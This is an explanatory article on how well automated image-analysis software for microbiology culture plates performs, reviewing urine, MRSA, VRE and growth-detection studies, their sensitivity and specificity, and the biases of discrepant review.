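Suppose a robot plates urine with a 1-microlitre loop and 11 colonies grow. Each colony represents 1,000 CFU/mL, so the result is 11,000 CFU/mL, just above a threshold of 10,000, and a technologist should work up the plate. But if two pairs of colonies touch and the software counts each pair as one, it gets nine colonies, or 9,000 CFU/mL, and classifies the plate as having no significant growth.

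Missing two colonies on a plate with 200 gives 198,000 CFU/mL instead of 200,000. Both figures are far above the 10,000 threshold, and also above the 100,000 that the hospital in Riyadh used. Software can therefore count crowded plates roughly without harm, but near the threshold an error of two colonies can change the result. In Milwaukee, the software flagged 170 plates that technologists had called negative, and 43 of those disagreements were over a count close to ten colonies.

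Even a perfect count would not make the threshold much more reliable. If urine contains exactly 10,000 CFU/mL, one microlitre holds ten on average, but the number in each sample varies by chance. If the bacteria are randomly scattered, the typical variation is the square root of the average, here about three. With perfect incubation and an exact loop, this urine would still produce nine colonies or fewer 46% of the time, and real loops are far from exact. Chiu and colleagues plated each of their 1,519 urines twice, once for APAS and once for the normal routine. They thought two of the disagreements could have affected a patient's care. In one of these, the routine plate grew *E. coli* while the APAS plate had fewer than ten colonies, a difference that chance in the plating could explain without any misreading.

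### Trading missed positives for extra work

A laboratory can guard against miscounts near ten by lowering the number of colonies at which the software flags a plate. In the Milwaukee study, technologists found between one and nine colonies on 184 of the 1,581 plates. A rule that sent every plate with any growth to a person would catch the nine-colony plate in the example. It would also give staff up to 184 more plates to look at (about one in nine of the total), most of which would not matter.

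Setting a minimum colony size involves the same trade-off. Of the 170 extra flags in Milwaukee, 116 came from microcolonies, colonies no more than 0.2 millimetres across that the technologists had usually not seen. When Faron and colleagues reanalysed the images with software that ignored microcolonies, specificity rose from 69.9% to 90.0%. They did not know what the microcolonies were, so they could not say whether ignoring them was safe. Weber and colleagues describe a larger study from 2020, with 12,931 urine cultures, in which the software missed nine positives, eight of them because it had been set to ignore microcolonies.

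The trade-off for colour depends on the size of the bubble. In the MRSA study, Faron and colleagues deliberately made it large. The software flagged all 1,367 plates that technologists had read as positive, but also 5,210 that they had read as negative, so a technologist would look at almost four unnecessary plates for each positive one. About three-quarters of the extra flags were borderline colours, and most of the rest were specimen residue. Shrinking the bubble would have removed many of these flags, but would eventually have excluded a pale MRSA colony.

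When a count is uncertain, DeepColony calculates a range for each species and uses the upper end. This is one reason it classified as positive 194 plates that technologists had called contaminated.

Software can also send a plate to a person instead of classifying it. APAS has a "review" category for plates that do not fit its other categories, such as those with heavy mixed growth, and the rectal screening protocol for PhenoMATRIX PLUS has a rule called "Send to Reader". Both are a form of supervision, because they direct a person to the plates on which the software is least reliable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Microbial Colony Analysis* that some plates should never be given a colony count. When *Proteus* bacteria swarm across the agar in a continuous film, there are no separate colonies to count, so the software should request a review.

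A review category helps only when something in the image indicates a problem. If the software filters out a microcolony, it treats the plate as empty and classifies it as negative without flagging it for review.

### What makes a plate hard to read

Pinpoint colonies are difficult for the software partly because they occupy so little of the image. The WASPLab camera in the DeepColony study resolved 24.5 micrometres per pixel, so a colony 0.2 millimetres wide is only about eight pixels across and looks much like a speck of dirt. When colonies are crowded, growth is obvious, but the software may count several colonies as one. DeepColony cannot reliably name the species inside a confluent area, where a second organism could be hidden, and technologists have much the same difficulty.

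Mixed growth is hard to interpret even when the colonies are well separated, because different species can look alike. DeepColony sometimes confused group B streptococcus with enterococci, and *Lactobacillus* with *Aerococcus*, which also forms small colonies. Colonies of one species can also look different from each other on the same plate. Nobody had identified every colony on real mixed plates, so Signoroni and colleagues tuned and tested the grouping on 1,000 virtual plates, made by combining colonies of up to three strains. Real mixtures may be harder, since bacteria growing side by side can affect each other's appearance.

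The plate itself can also cause software errors. Besides reflections at the rim, Li and colleagues list bubbles, scratches and condensation. They also note that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can release pigment into the surrounding agar, which interferes with methods that depend on a stable background colour.

Changing the brand of agar can cause trouble for the same reason. MRSA colonies are pink on one maker's agar, green on another's and mauve on a third's, so Copan's software needs a different colour setting for each. According to Thermo Fisher's *AI-enabled IVD culture plate imaging, reading and reporting*, the FDA clearance for the APAS urine module covers particular Thermo Fisher blood and MacConkey agars. A laboratory that changes supplier to save money or because of a shortage may therefore be using the software under conditions in which it wasn't tested.

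Learned systems can also lose accuracy when they move to another hospital. Weber and colleagues measured BacterioSight's performance by the area under the curve, the chance that the software ranks a random positive plate above a random negative one. This was at least 0.98 when the software was tested at the institution that supplied its training images, but the lower limit fell to 0.90 when it was tested at a different institution. Differences in how the two laboratories label plates may explain some of the drop.

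Short incubation makes all of this harder because young colonies are small and have not developed their usual colour or shape. The effect is clearest in moulds, which grow slowly. For MoldVision, Weber and colleagues' smartphone system, an accuracy score that accounts for both missed and false identifications rose from 38.8% on the first two days of growth to 92.1% on days three to five. Urinary bacteria grow much faster, but laboratories are also trying to read them earlier. The images used for DeepColony were taken after 17 to 23 hours of incubation, whereas the Canadian laboratories using PhenoMATRIX took theirs at about 16 hours. At the San Diego laboratory where Chiu and colleagues tested APAS, staff returned every urine plate to the incubator after the first reading, whether or not anything had grown, and ran it through the machine again at 48 hours.

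## How often does the software misread urine cultures?

In published evaluations, plate-sorting software has missed between one in 500 and one in 17 of the urine cultures that people called positive. Much of that variation is due to differing definitions of a positive culture, and few of the missed cultures appear to be infections that a laboratory would have reported. False alarms are far more common, and in most of the studies the software flagged between a tenth and a third of the plates that people called negative.

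### Who has tested it

APAS has had the most testing. In *Evaluation of an Image Analysis Device (APAS) for Screening Urine Cultures* (2016), Glasson, Hill and colleagues compared it with a panel of microbiologists and with a laboratory's routine results on 2,163 cultures. They report that APAS found every case the laboratory had reported. The larger trial behind the FDA's 2016 decision, described earlier, ran in 2014 and 2015 at one American and two Australian laboratories. *Multicenter Evaluation of an Image Analysis Device (APAS)* (2017) gives the results. Three microbiologists at each site read the plates by eye, and the reference was whatever at least two of them agreed on. John Glasson, the lead author of both studies, and three co-authors of the larger one worked for LBT Innovations, the Australian company that developed APAS.

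In 2020, Brenton, Waters and colleagues reported the first test of the newer model in *Clinical evaluation of the APAS® Independence*. They collected 3,000 urine specimens at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne and used 881 to compare the software with the laboratory's own results. They used a sample of the rest to study how much microbiologists disagree. Two of the four authors worked for the companies behind APAS. Clever Culture Systems also supported the 2022 San Diego study by Chiu and colleagues.

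Much of the evidence on Copan's PhenoMATRIX comes from conference posters that Copan hosts on its websites. Timm and Culbreath tested about 5,050 urines in Albuquerque with research support from Copan (*Expert Image Analysis by COPAN WASPLab™ to Evaluate Urine Cultures*). Poutanen, Bourke and colleagues trained the software on 2,000 plates from their Toronto laboratory, then tested it on 2,872 consecutive urines from spring 2018 (*Use of Copan's WASPLab PhenoMATRIX Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). They thank Copan's staff for helping to set up the software.

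The newest accuracy figures, for BD Kiestra's urine application, come from *Evaluation of the BD urine culture application* (van der Walt, Naidu and colleagues, 2026). The team tested the software at an Edmonton laboratory that handles more than 25,000 urine cultures a month, using consecutive eligible specimens from a single 24-hour period. Two technologists read each image without seeing the software's result, and a third settled any disagreement. The team describes its study as independent and notes that industry sponsored most of the key earlier ones. It also cites a sensitivity of 99.8% at a threshold of 10,000 CFU/mL from the 2020 multi-site study of WASPLab by Faron's group. In the other recent study, Davidson and colleagues measured how quickly PhenoMATRIX got results out and gave no accuracy figures.

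The table shows results from before any disagreements were rechecked, except possibly the Toronto figures. In the Edmonton paper, "positive" means a plate with little growth, so that paper's two percentages are swapped in the table to match the others.

| Study | Software | Cultures | What counted as positive | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasson and colleagues, 2017 | APAS prototypes | 9,224 | Panel thought the plate needed more work | 99.0% | 84.5% |
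| Brenton and colleagues, 2020 | APAS Independence | 881 | 10,000 CFU/mL or more | 94.2% | 79.2% |
| Timm and Culbreath, undated | PhenoMATRIX | 5,053 | More than 10 colonies | 98.3% | 77.6% |
| Poutanen and colleagues, 2019 | PhenoMATRIX | 1,767 of 2,872 | Significant growth | 94.8% | 99.8% |
| van der Walt and colleagues, 2026 | BD Kiestra | 1,251 | 1,000 CFU/mL or more | 98.9% | 89.9% |

### What the software missed

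In the 2017 trial, APAS called 69 plates negative that the panel had called positive. But the panel called 71% of the urines positive, while the three laboratories' positive rate was 31%. The panel members had no clinical notes and could not run even basic identification tests, which Glasson and colleagues think made them cautious. The laboratories had reported about 30 of the 69 plates as no growth and another 35 as no significant growth.

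Those numbers leave four cases, but the paper discusses eight. Two of the eight look like mix-ups, because the panel recorded *E. coli* but the stored images showed no such colonies. In another, the laboratory reported *Aerococcus urinae*, which can need longer incubation, and no colonies were visible in the images. On the other five plates, APAS undercounted very small colonies or called a complicated mixture negative. Even if all eight were real infections, APAS would have missed about one in 350 of the cultures that the laboratories reported as positive.

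When only growth of 10,000 CFU/mL or more counts as positive, misses are rarer but false alarms are more common. In the FDA's analysis of the same trial, republished by Innolitics, the ten misses mentioned earlier at that level of growth give a sensitivity of 99.8%. But the software flagged 2,086 of the 2,145 specimens with lighter growth. A laboratory that ignores light growth would count all of those as false alarms, for a specificity of only about 47%.

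Brenton and colleagues used a threshold of 10,000 CFU/mL, and APAS Independence missed 26 of 449 positives. On 24 of the 26 plates, a mixture of skin and genital bacteria had grown to just above the threshold, and the laboratory had reported contamination. The other two had a hazy growth of slow-growing streptococci. Brenton and colleagues argue that, in a fully connected laboratory, a raised white-cell count would have prompted a person to check one of these two plates, so they put the clinically relevant sensitivity at 99.8%, or 448 of 449. That figure is a projection, since the instrument was not connected to the laboratory's information system during the study. It also counts the 24 contaminated cultures as correct readings, although leaving them out would barely change the result.

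The Toronto sensitivity of 94.8% applies only to the 1,767 plates that PhenoMATRIX classified. The software left the other 1,105, or 38.5%, to technologists. The poster's percentages imply that the classified plates included only about 135 positives, of which the software missed about seven. If the share of positive urines was similar to that in the two Canadian laboratories that Davidson and colleagues studied (23% to 29%), the full set contained at least 660 positives, most of which were probably among the plates left to technologists. Poutanen and colleagues report that every miss was a lactobacillus, a usually harmless genital bacterium, and that the laboratory had not considered any of them significant. So the software missed nothing important, but the plates it classified were easier than those in the other studies.

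In Edmonton, the BD application placed 382 plates in its lowest categories, meaning fewer than ten colonies from 10 microlitres of urine. The technologists saw more growth than that on nine of them. When van der Walt and colleagues reviewed the images, they attributed the disagreement on eight of the nine to heavy growth of very fine colonies, which suggests contamination from the genital tract. The technologists had originally put only two of the nine in the heaviest category. The reviewers could not recheck the plates or the urine because the laboratory had already finished with them.

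Most of the misses, then, were small, faint or slow-growing colonies. According to the FDA memorandum, APAS Compact detects colonies on blood agar 95% of the time once they reach about 0.6 millimetres for group B streptococcus, 0.9 for *E. coli* and 2.5 for *Proteus mirabilis*, which tends to spread in a thin film. The risk of missing a whole plate is lower than these sizes suggest, because the software needs to detect only one colony to flag the plate. Time also matters. With a laboratory strain of *Lactobacillus*, the software recognised the expected type of colony on none of nine images at 18 or 20 hours, but on six of nine at 22 hours.

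These organisms are usually harmless in otherwise healthy adults, but may not be in the patients the FDA memorandum lists as untested: pregnant women, people with weakened immune systems, and those with persistent or complicated infections. The memorandum also lists urine collected by an invasive procedure, in which even a few colonies can be significant. Brenton and colleagues included kidney transplant recipients, catheterised inpatients and cancer patients, but gave no separate results for them. A laboratory that serves such patients would have to do its own tests of the software on their urine, or keep their plates out of automatic sorting.

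### When the software and the technologist disagree

Chiu and colleagues found disagreements about growth in roughly one urine in 20. They report 72 of 1,519 (4.74%) in their abstract but 74 (4.87%) in their results, and they considered 72 of the 74 clinically unimportant. All the disagreements involved urines that had grown something.

The researchers say they could not determine which workflow was more accurate. They had plated each urine twice, so some differences could have come from the plating. Two of the disagreements might have affected a patient's care. In one, described earlier, only the routine plate had significant growth of *E. coli*. In the other, the technologist reading the routine plate dismissed the growth as mixed flora, but the APAS plate yielded *Proteus mirabilis*, a common cause of urinary infections.

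The two workflows also identified different organisms in 56 urines, and in about three-quarters of these the APAS workflow found the extra organism. Chiu and colleagues suspect that technologists looked more closely at plates the machine had flagged. A technologist checked every plate after APAS had sorted it, so the study measures how well the software and a technologist perform together and is weaker evidence about the software alone.

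Many other evaluators have tried to settle such disagreements by discrepant review, which means re-examining only the plates on which the software and the technologist disagreed. This can correct human errors. In Edmonton, the BD application flagged 42 plates that the technologists had put in the low-growth group. Review showed that the technologists had overlooked tiny or faint colonies on 14 of them. Another 20 were flagged because the software counts all the colonies on a plate together, while the laboratory counts each type separately. After the review, the software's specificity rose from 89.9% to 97.9%, and its sensitivity hardly changed.

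But discrepant review also biases the results in the software's favor. Every plate the reviewer re-examines already counts as a software error. The reviewer can either confirm the error or reclassify it as a success, so sensitivity and specificity can rise but never fall. Plates on which the software and the technologist made the same mistake count as successes, and nobody re-examines them.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 plates are truly positive. The technologist and the software each miss six, including four that both miss because the colonies are faint, and neither makes any other mistake. The software's true sensitivity is 294 out of 300, or 98.0%. The two disagree on only four plates, two missed by the software and two by the technologist. A perfect reviewer gets these four plates right, but the four positives that both readers missed are still counted as correct negatives. That leaves 296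 known positives, of which the software missed two, so its sensitivity appears to be 99.3%.

The Albuquerque poster shows how much a review can change the results. Before the review, the software was counted as missing 51 of 3,060 positives. Timm and Culbreath had a microbiologist review the disagreements without knowing which result came from the software, which prevents favouritism. The reviewer decided that 49 of the 51 were negative after all, and that 47 of the software's 447 false alarms had real growth. Sensitivity rose from 98.3% to 99.9%, and specificity from 77.6% to 80.0%. But nobody re-examined the 1,546 plates that both readers had called negative. If just 1% of those had growth that both had overlooked, the software would have missed about 17 positives instead of two.

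Brenton and colleagues tested a remedy on their own data. A panel re-examined a sample of the plates on which the software and the laboratory had agreed, along with plates on which they had disagreed, and the team used the results to correct the estimates for the whole set. Specificity rose from 79.2% to 87.7%, but sensitivity fell from 94.2% to 91.9%. Conventional discrepant review of the same data raised both figures. The corrected sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval of 87.9% to 94.8%, so the fall could be due to chance. Still, to the team's credit, two company employees put their names to a method that lowered the estimate of their product's sensitivity, the measure that matters most for safety.

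A better design avoids the problem by having several people read every plate from the start. The 2017 APAS trial did this, and so did the Edmonton study for its initial figures. A panel can still be wrong, and *Observations on Variations in Manual Reading of Cultures* (Glasson, Hill and colleagues, 2016) describes how members of its own panels differed. Unlike the APAS panel, the Edmonton technologists read the same photographs as the software, so neither could have seen a colony that was too faint to show up in the image.

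### One thousand urine cultures

The 2017 trial is the best basis for a worked example because its sensitivity of 99.0% and specificity of 84.5% do not depend on discrepant review. In this example, 300 of 1,000 urine plates are positive, which is close to the 31% that the trial's laboratories reported.

The software misses 3 (1%) of the 300 positives and flags the other 297. It also flags about 109 (15.5%) of the 700 negatives, which go to a technologist needlessly. Technologists then have about 406 plates to read instead of 1,000. The software calls the other 594 or so negative, and all but the 3 missed positives are, so the negative predictive value is about 99.5%.

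The next table repeats the calculation with more and with fewer positives.

| Positive plates in 1,000 | Missed positives | Needless flags | Correctly cleared | Negative predictive value | Share of flagged plates that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 7 | 47 | 254 | 97.3% | 94% |
| 300 | 3 | 109 | 592 | 99.5% | 73% |
| 100 | 1 | 140 | 761 | 99.9% | 42% |

A patient with a positive culture has a one in 100 chance that the software will miss it, whether there are 100 positives or 700. The almost perfect negative predictive value with 100 positives therefore doesn't mean that the software is better at finding growth. With 100 positives, technologists read only about 239 plates, more than half of which have no growth. With 700, they read about 740, so the software saves much less labour.

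The trial's confidence interval for sensitivity, which accounts only for chance, allows for two to four misses in the main example. The number of needless flags could vary more, because specificity ranged from 81.9% to 90.1% among the three sites. There would be about 127 needless flags at the lowest specificity and about 69 at the highest.

The choice of study makes a bigger difference. Based on the uncorrected Melbourne results for APAS Independence, the software would miss about 17 of the 300 positives and flag about 146 negatives, giving a negative predictive value of 97.0%. Nearly all of the 17 would be contaminated specimens like those Brenton and colleagues describe. The definition of a positive matters just as much. If all 300 positives have at least 10,000 CFU/mL, the software would miss less than one on average, based on the FDA's counts. But if light growth is as common among the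 other 700 plates as it was in the trial, about 370 of them would go to a technologist, more than three times as many as in the main example.

Even a low miss rate means many missed positives in a large laboratory. Dynacare, one of the two laboratories that Davidson and colleagues studied, processes about 650,000 urines a year, and 29% of its cultures are positive. It uses PhenoMATRIX, but software with the 2017 APAS sensitivity would miss nearly 1,900 positives a year there. Most would be plates with only a few colonies. The rest would be more serious, but a director could not determine their number from a validation on a few hundred plates. If one positive in every 1,000 were a serious miss, a validation with 300 positives would have about a 74% chance of including no serious misses.

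### Counting and naming the colonies

Software sorts plates better than it describes what is on them. Li and colleagues judge that the evidence in clinical microbiology is stronger for sorting whole plates than for counting colonies. In the 2017 trial, APAS matched the panel's count for 84.4% of the cultures. When they differed, APAS was too high about four times out of five, and nearly all of its counts were within a factor of ten of the panel's. Overcounting is safer than undercounting because it sends the plate to a person.

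Naming the organism is harder. The BD application in Edmonton used colony colour and shape to suggest an organism whenever a plate appeared to have one main type of growth. Van der Walt and colleagues checked its suggestions for plates with heavy growth against their technologists' readings of the images.

| Software's label for heavy, mostly single growth | Plates given the label | Technologists agreed | Plates the label should have covered but did not |
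|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 128 | 89 (70%) | 1 |
| *Enterococcus* | 134 | 34 (25%) | 4 |
| *Klebsiella* and related bacteria | 43 | 18 (42%) | 0 |

The software found nearly all the plates with each organism, but it also gave the same label to many plates without it. For *Enterococcus*, three in four labels were wrong. Most of these errors came from a fine, hazy, light-blue growth that technologists could tell apart from the small blue colonies of *Enterococcus*. Van der Walt and colleagues suspect that the growth was lactobacillus-like genital flora and that the software's training images included too few examples of it. Earlier studies of the application had not reported the problem.

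PhenoMATRIX had a similar weakness in Albuquerque. Timm and Culbreath had it sort 181 known organisms into broad groups. It correctly grouped all 20 enterococci but only 24 of 37 streptococci, and its most common error was classifying a streptococcus as an enterococcus.

Many of the wrong *E. coli* labels in Edmonton arose instead because the software mistook a mixed culture for a pure one. It recognised only 121 of the 222 plates that the technologists considered heavy mixed growth. The result of an antibiotic test on a mixture of bacteria may not apply to the one causing the infection, so a technologist first has to grow each type separately. Van der Walt and colleagues therefore recommend using the *E. coli* label to decide which plates to read first, but advise against using it to order antibiotic testing straight from the original plate.

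## How does it perform on screening swabs, wounds and other specimens?

Plate-sorting software does best on screening swabs. In published studies it missed fewer than one in 20 of the positives that technologists found, and often none. For wounds, tissue, pus and respiratory specimens, the best evidence is a single 2024 study of whether software can tell a plate with growth from one without. Much of a technologist's work on these specimens is distinguishing harmful bacteria from the harmless ones growing beside them, and researchers have barely begun to test software on that task.

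### One colour to look for

Hospitals look for carriers of resistant bacteria by swabbing the nose, groin or rectum and spreading the specimen on chromogenic agar containing an antibiotic that suppresses most other bacteria. The software only has to detect whether the plate has a colony of the target colour.

Gammel, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Automated Plate Assessment System (APAS Independence) and Artificial Intelligence*, tested APAS on nose swabs from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and two affiliated hospitals. Over five months the machine sorted 5,913 MRSA plates. Staff then shuffled the plates and gave them to a technologist who did not know the software's result. APAS flagged all 236 plates that technologists read as positive (100% sensitivity) and 152 that they read as negative (97.3% specificity).

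Five of those 152 plates did have MRSA. Each had one or two pink colonies near the edge that the technologist had overlooked, and laboratory tests confirmed they were MRSA. The other 147 were false alarms. On 85 plates the specimen had left a pink stain, on 44 another organism had grown in a similar colour, and on 18 the agar had cracks or other defects.

Sensitivity is calculated only from the positives, so a figure of 100% is less certain than it would be if every plate counted. By the rule of thumb used earlier for dropped tubes, no misses among 236 positives is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.3%.

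The MRSA study by Faron and colleagues, which used Copan's colour "bubble", covered 57,690 swabs at four laboratories in Italy, the Netherlands and Canada. The software missed none of 1,367 positives, which gives a tighter upper limit on the miss rate of about 0.2%. Specificity ranged from 90.0% to 96.0% among the sites.

The same group published a still larger study, *Automatic Digital Analysis of Chromogenic Media for Vancomycin-Resistant-Enterococcus Screens Using Copan WASPLab* (Faron, Buchan and colleagues, 2016). It covered vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE), gut bacteria that resist an important hospital antibiotic. Weber and colleagues, who credit the study to another team, report that the software missed no positives among 104,730 specimens from three laboratories and had a specificity of 89.5%. It flagged 10,348 plates that technologists had called negative, about four-fifths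 of them because of specimen residue or yeast. Slides hosted by SCACM, a clinical microbiology association, describe the specimens as rectal swabs, which can carry stool onto the plate.

Reviewers decided that technologists had missed 153 positives in the MRSA study, about 10% of the total, and 499 in the VRE study. These figures are less certain than the five from Johns Hopkins because the reviewers had only photographs. In the MRSA study, this meant nobody could test whether a small coloured colony really was MRSA.

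Copan's newer software produces fewer false positives. Cherkaoui, Renzi and Schrenzel (2023), in *Evaluation of PhenoMATRIX and PhenoMATRIX PLUS for the screening of MRSA*, trained a neural network on 6,771 plates from their own Geneva laboratory and tested it on 17,223 more. Its specificity was 99.1%, compared with 92.4% at one laboratory in the earlier MRSA study that used the same brand of agar with the colour bubble. The Geneva software missed two of 868 positives. Both had a few small, pale colonies that technologists recognised and a genetic test confirmed.

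Cherkaoui and colleagues then used the same settings in PhenoMATRIX PLUS, a version that can also report negatives and discard their plates. On 1,409 further specimens, it missed none of the 45 positives, but specificity fell to about 95%, and they do not explain why. With so few positives, the true miss rate could be 6% or more.

BD Kiestra's MRSA application does not seem to have been tested independently. Several BD employees co-wrote the first evaluation, *Automated detection of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus with the MRSA CHROM imaging application* (McElvania, Mindel and colleagues, 2024). The study used 1,593 nose swabs collected in 2019 at two American sites and one Canadian one. Two technologists read each image without seeing the software's result, and a third settled disagreements. The software's sensitivity was 98.2% overall, but 91.3% at one site, where it missed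 four of 46 positives. At the other two sites it was 99.6% and 98.0%.

An independent reviewer found no visible reason for 28 of the software's 42 false alarms. The software also missed six plates that technologists had called positive, but three of these showed no coloured colonies on review.

| Study | Target and software | Plates | Positives the software missed | Extra positives found on review | Specificity before review |
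|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faron and colleagues, 2016 | MRSA, WASPLab | 57,690 | 0 of 1,367 | 153 | 90.7% |
| Faron and colleagues, 2016 | VRE, WASPLab | 104,730 | 0 | 499 | 89.5% |
| Gammel and colleagues, 2021 | MRSA, APAS Independence | 5,913 | 0 of 236 | 5 | 97.3% |
| Cherkaoui and colleagues, 2023 | MRSA, PhenoMATRIX | 17,223 | 2 of 868 | 0 | 99.1% |
| McElvania and colleagues, 2024 | MRSA, BD Kiestra | 1,593 | 6 of 325 | 11 | 96.7% |

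Even at these specificities, false alarms can make up a large share of flagged plates in screening, because few patients carry the target. In the BD study, where 20% of all specimens were positive, 88% of flagged plates were positive. McElvania and colleagues put MRSA carriage among hospital inpatients at about 5%. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 61% of flagged plates would be positive, which is what Johns Hopkins found. A technologist therefore still has to check every flagged plate before anyone isolates a patient.

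Results for other targets also show few misses and many false alarms. In *PhenoMATRIX™ for the screening of Group B Streptococcus*, a study of swabs from pregnant women, the software found all 108 positives among 830 plates but also flagged 71 negatives. Weber and colleagues describe an earlier study of 676 such swabs in which specificity was 63.0% with the software and 95.4% for the same agar without it. After 48 hours, the software found every true positive, while the agar alone revealed 90.3%.

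For throat infections, *Automated Detection of Streptococcus pyogenes Pharyngitis* reports that the software flagged orange colonies on 110 plates. Technologists looking at the same images saw orange colonies on 93 of these, and on none of the 361 plates that the software had classified as negative.

Rectal swabs create a lot of checking for staff. In the rectal screening study of PhenoMATRIX PLUS mentioned earlier, the software sent 594 of 4,517 specimens (about one in eight) to a person who found either no growth or nothing of interest.

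### The same software with more bacteria on the plate

The neonatal intensive care units at Johns Hopkins screen babies for ordinary *Staphylococcus aureus* as well as MRSA. The agar for this is the MRSA agar without the antibiotic cefoxitin, so more of the nose's normal bacteria survive. Gammel and colleagues ran 744 of these plates through the software designed for MRSA. This was outside the software's intended use, but it came close to an experiment on what happens when harmless bacteria can grow too.

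Review confirmed *S. aureus* on 143 of the plates. The software missed five of them and the technologists missed a different five, so each had a sensitivity of 96.5%. The software's five misses were all single colonies where the robot had first put down the specimen, among unusually heavy normal growth and specimen material.

The software missed none of the 241 confirmed positives on the MRSA plates. If it were equally good on both kinds of agar, the chance of all five misses falling on the *S. aureus* plates would be under 1%. The patients also differed, so the agar may not be the whole explanation. Gammel and colleagues think the extra growth on the *S. aureus* plates made them harder for software trained on MRSA agar, and most wound and respiratory cultures have far more of this growth.

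### Growth or no growth on 3,844 plates

In *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence for bacterial growth monitoring*, Jacot, Gizha and colleagues (2024) extended BD's urine software to specimens of any type. They tested it at Lausanne University Hospital on specimens collected between December 2019 and February 2021, using five kinds of agar. BD developed the software, paid for the data collection and plate reviews, and employed five of the co-authors at some point. The hospital's staff reviewed the data and the software's performance independently. The software was not available for clinical use.

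The question for each plate was whether anything had grown. The table's last column gives examples of what a technologist would still have to decide after getting the right answer to that question.

| Specimen group | Plates | What a "growth" call leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Urine | 970 | Is there enough growth to suggest infection? |
| Tissue and pus | 957 | Did the colony come from the infection, or from skin touched during sampling? |
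| Respiratory | 840 | Does anything stand out from normal mouth and throat bacteria? |
| Blood culture | 421 | Which organism is it, and is there more than one? |
| Urogenital | 410 | Does anything stand out from normal genital bacteria? |
| Superficial wound | 150 | Are these skin bacteria or the cause of an infection? |
| Ear, nose and throat | 96 | Are these normal residents or the cause of an infection? |

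For blood cultures, laboratories put blood into bottles of broth, and a separate machine monitors the bottles for growth. The Lausanne blood culture plates came from bottles that had already tested positive, so the results don't measure how often the software would miss a bloodstream infection.

The line photographed every plate 15 times over 48 hours. Two microbiologists from a pool of 25 judged each image, and a third settled the 3.2% of cases in which they disagreed. At 48 hours they saw growth on 2,461 plates, ten of which the software missed. When two microbiologists re-examined the ten, they found that five were human mistakes, in which marks on the agar from the start had been taken for colonies. The software had therefore missed growth on five of the 1,282 plates it called empty, and its sensitivity was 99.8%. Its specificity was 92.0%, with 111 false alarms.

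Sensitivity was lower at 24 hours (99.1%), when the software missed about one in 110 of the plates on which people could already see growth.

Jacot and colleagues report similar performance across the specimen groups, except for lower specificity on urogenital specimens. The evidence is weak for the smaller groups. If about two-thirds of the 96 ear, nose and throat plates grew something, as in the study overall, a system that detected growth on all of those could still miss one positive in 20 in wider use. The team also removed 41 plates because the microbiologists' readings were inconsistent, and these were probably among the hardest to read.

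The five missed plates all had very little growth. Three had a single colony, one had two, and one had a faint film on chocolate agar, a brown medium made with heated blood. The film was probably *Lactobacillus*, which did not matter because it came from a genital specimen. But one of the single colonies came from the tissue and pus group, where any growth could be significant. It was small and lay next to a defect in the agar.

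Two further plates gave inconsistent results over time. On one, the software correctly detected growth from 14 to 24 hours, but its confidence fell at 36 and 48 hours even as three colonies grew larger and clearer. BD had trained it only on images from the first 24 hours. Jacot and colleagues did not count this plate as a miss because the earlier results were right. On the other plate, where *Proteus* had probably swarmed, the software reported growth, then no growth, then growth again.

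Such reversals happened on 312 plates in all, mostly because of marks on the agar that were close to the software's threshold. BD planned an optional check to stop the system from releasing a plate as sterile if it had detected growth earlier.

Many of the false alarms were early detections of growth that people had not yet recognised. These made up 63% of the false alarms that the team re-examined on urogenital plates and 48% of those on chocolate agar. The remaining chocolate plates often had small manufacturing defects, and the software had been trained on fewer examples of that agar.

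False alarms also add up when a laboratory spreads one specimen on several plates, as it usually does with tissue. At a specificity of 92%, a sterile plate has an 8% chance of a false alarm. If false alarms on four plates from the same sterile specimen were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%, and a technologist would have to look at that share of sterile specimens.

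Extra plates can reduce misses, because an organism that the software overlooks on one plate may be obvious on another. That is less likely when the specimen contains so few bacteria that only one colony grows. The Lausanne results are for plates rather than patients, so they do not show how much extra plates help overall.

### Which colony matters?

Even a perfect growth detector would leave most of the reading to people, because 64% of the plates in Lausanne had growth that somebody would have to interpret.

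That decision is harder to automate because the photograph often doesn't contain enough information to make it. *Lactobacillus* is normal in a vaginal swab, but Jacot and colleagues note that it can be involved in a liver abscess. The colonies might look identical. To interpret them, the technologist needs to know where the specimen came from, and often how the doctor collected it and what is wrong with the patient.

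The meaning of a colony count also depends on the specimen. *Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Colony Counting System Across Multiple Culture Media* reports that many laboratories use a threshold of 10,000 CFU/mL for fluid washed out of the lungs, and describes colony counting as partly a matter of judgement. For tissue from an operation, one colony may be enough to act on.

Even in urine, the most standardised specimen, DeepColony detected growth more reliably than it interpreted it. Weber and colleagues report that it agreed with technologists on 99.2% of plates without growth, but on only 77% of plates that technologists considered contaminated, because it tended to treat harmless mixtures as important.

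Respiratory specimens make the problem worse because sputum picks up bacteria as it passes through the mouth. Growth is expected, so a growth alarm is not very informative. Jacot and colleagues doubt that early alerts would be much use here, since a slow-growing pathogen may still be hidden among the normal bacteria. An early alert could be valuable for fluid from a joint or from around the spinal cord, which is normally sterile. Growth was detectable by six hours on 43% of the tissue and pus plates that eventually grew something.

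### Why good results on urine do not carry over

The misses that researchers excused in the urine studies were mostly plates with a few small colonies. Similar misses would be serious in other specimens. If a laboratory used the same settings for tissue and ignored growth of fewer than ten colonies, it could discard the only evidence of an infected joint.

Tissue and wound cultures also present the software with unfamiliar conditions. They use agars that are uncommon in urine work, are incubated for longer, and may have blood, mucus or pus on the surface. The Lausanne software came from a urine product, and its known weaknesses match the gaps in its training: chocolate agar, images taken after 24 hours, and growth that does not form neat colonies. Jacot and colleagues do not claim to have covered every situation, and they recommend close supervision after a laboratory starts using such software.

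When the task is to name species rather than detect growth, a system can have high accuracy and still perform poorly. Weber and colleagues cite an early neural network for 18 species with an accuracy of 96.7% but an average sensitivity of 66.2%. For any one species, most colonies in the test belong to the other 17, so the network can score well by correctly ruling that species out, even though it misses, on average, a third of the colonies that do belong to it. For the worst species, it identified fewer than a quarter of the colonies.

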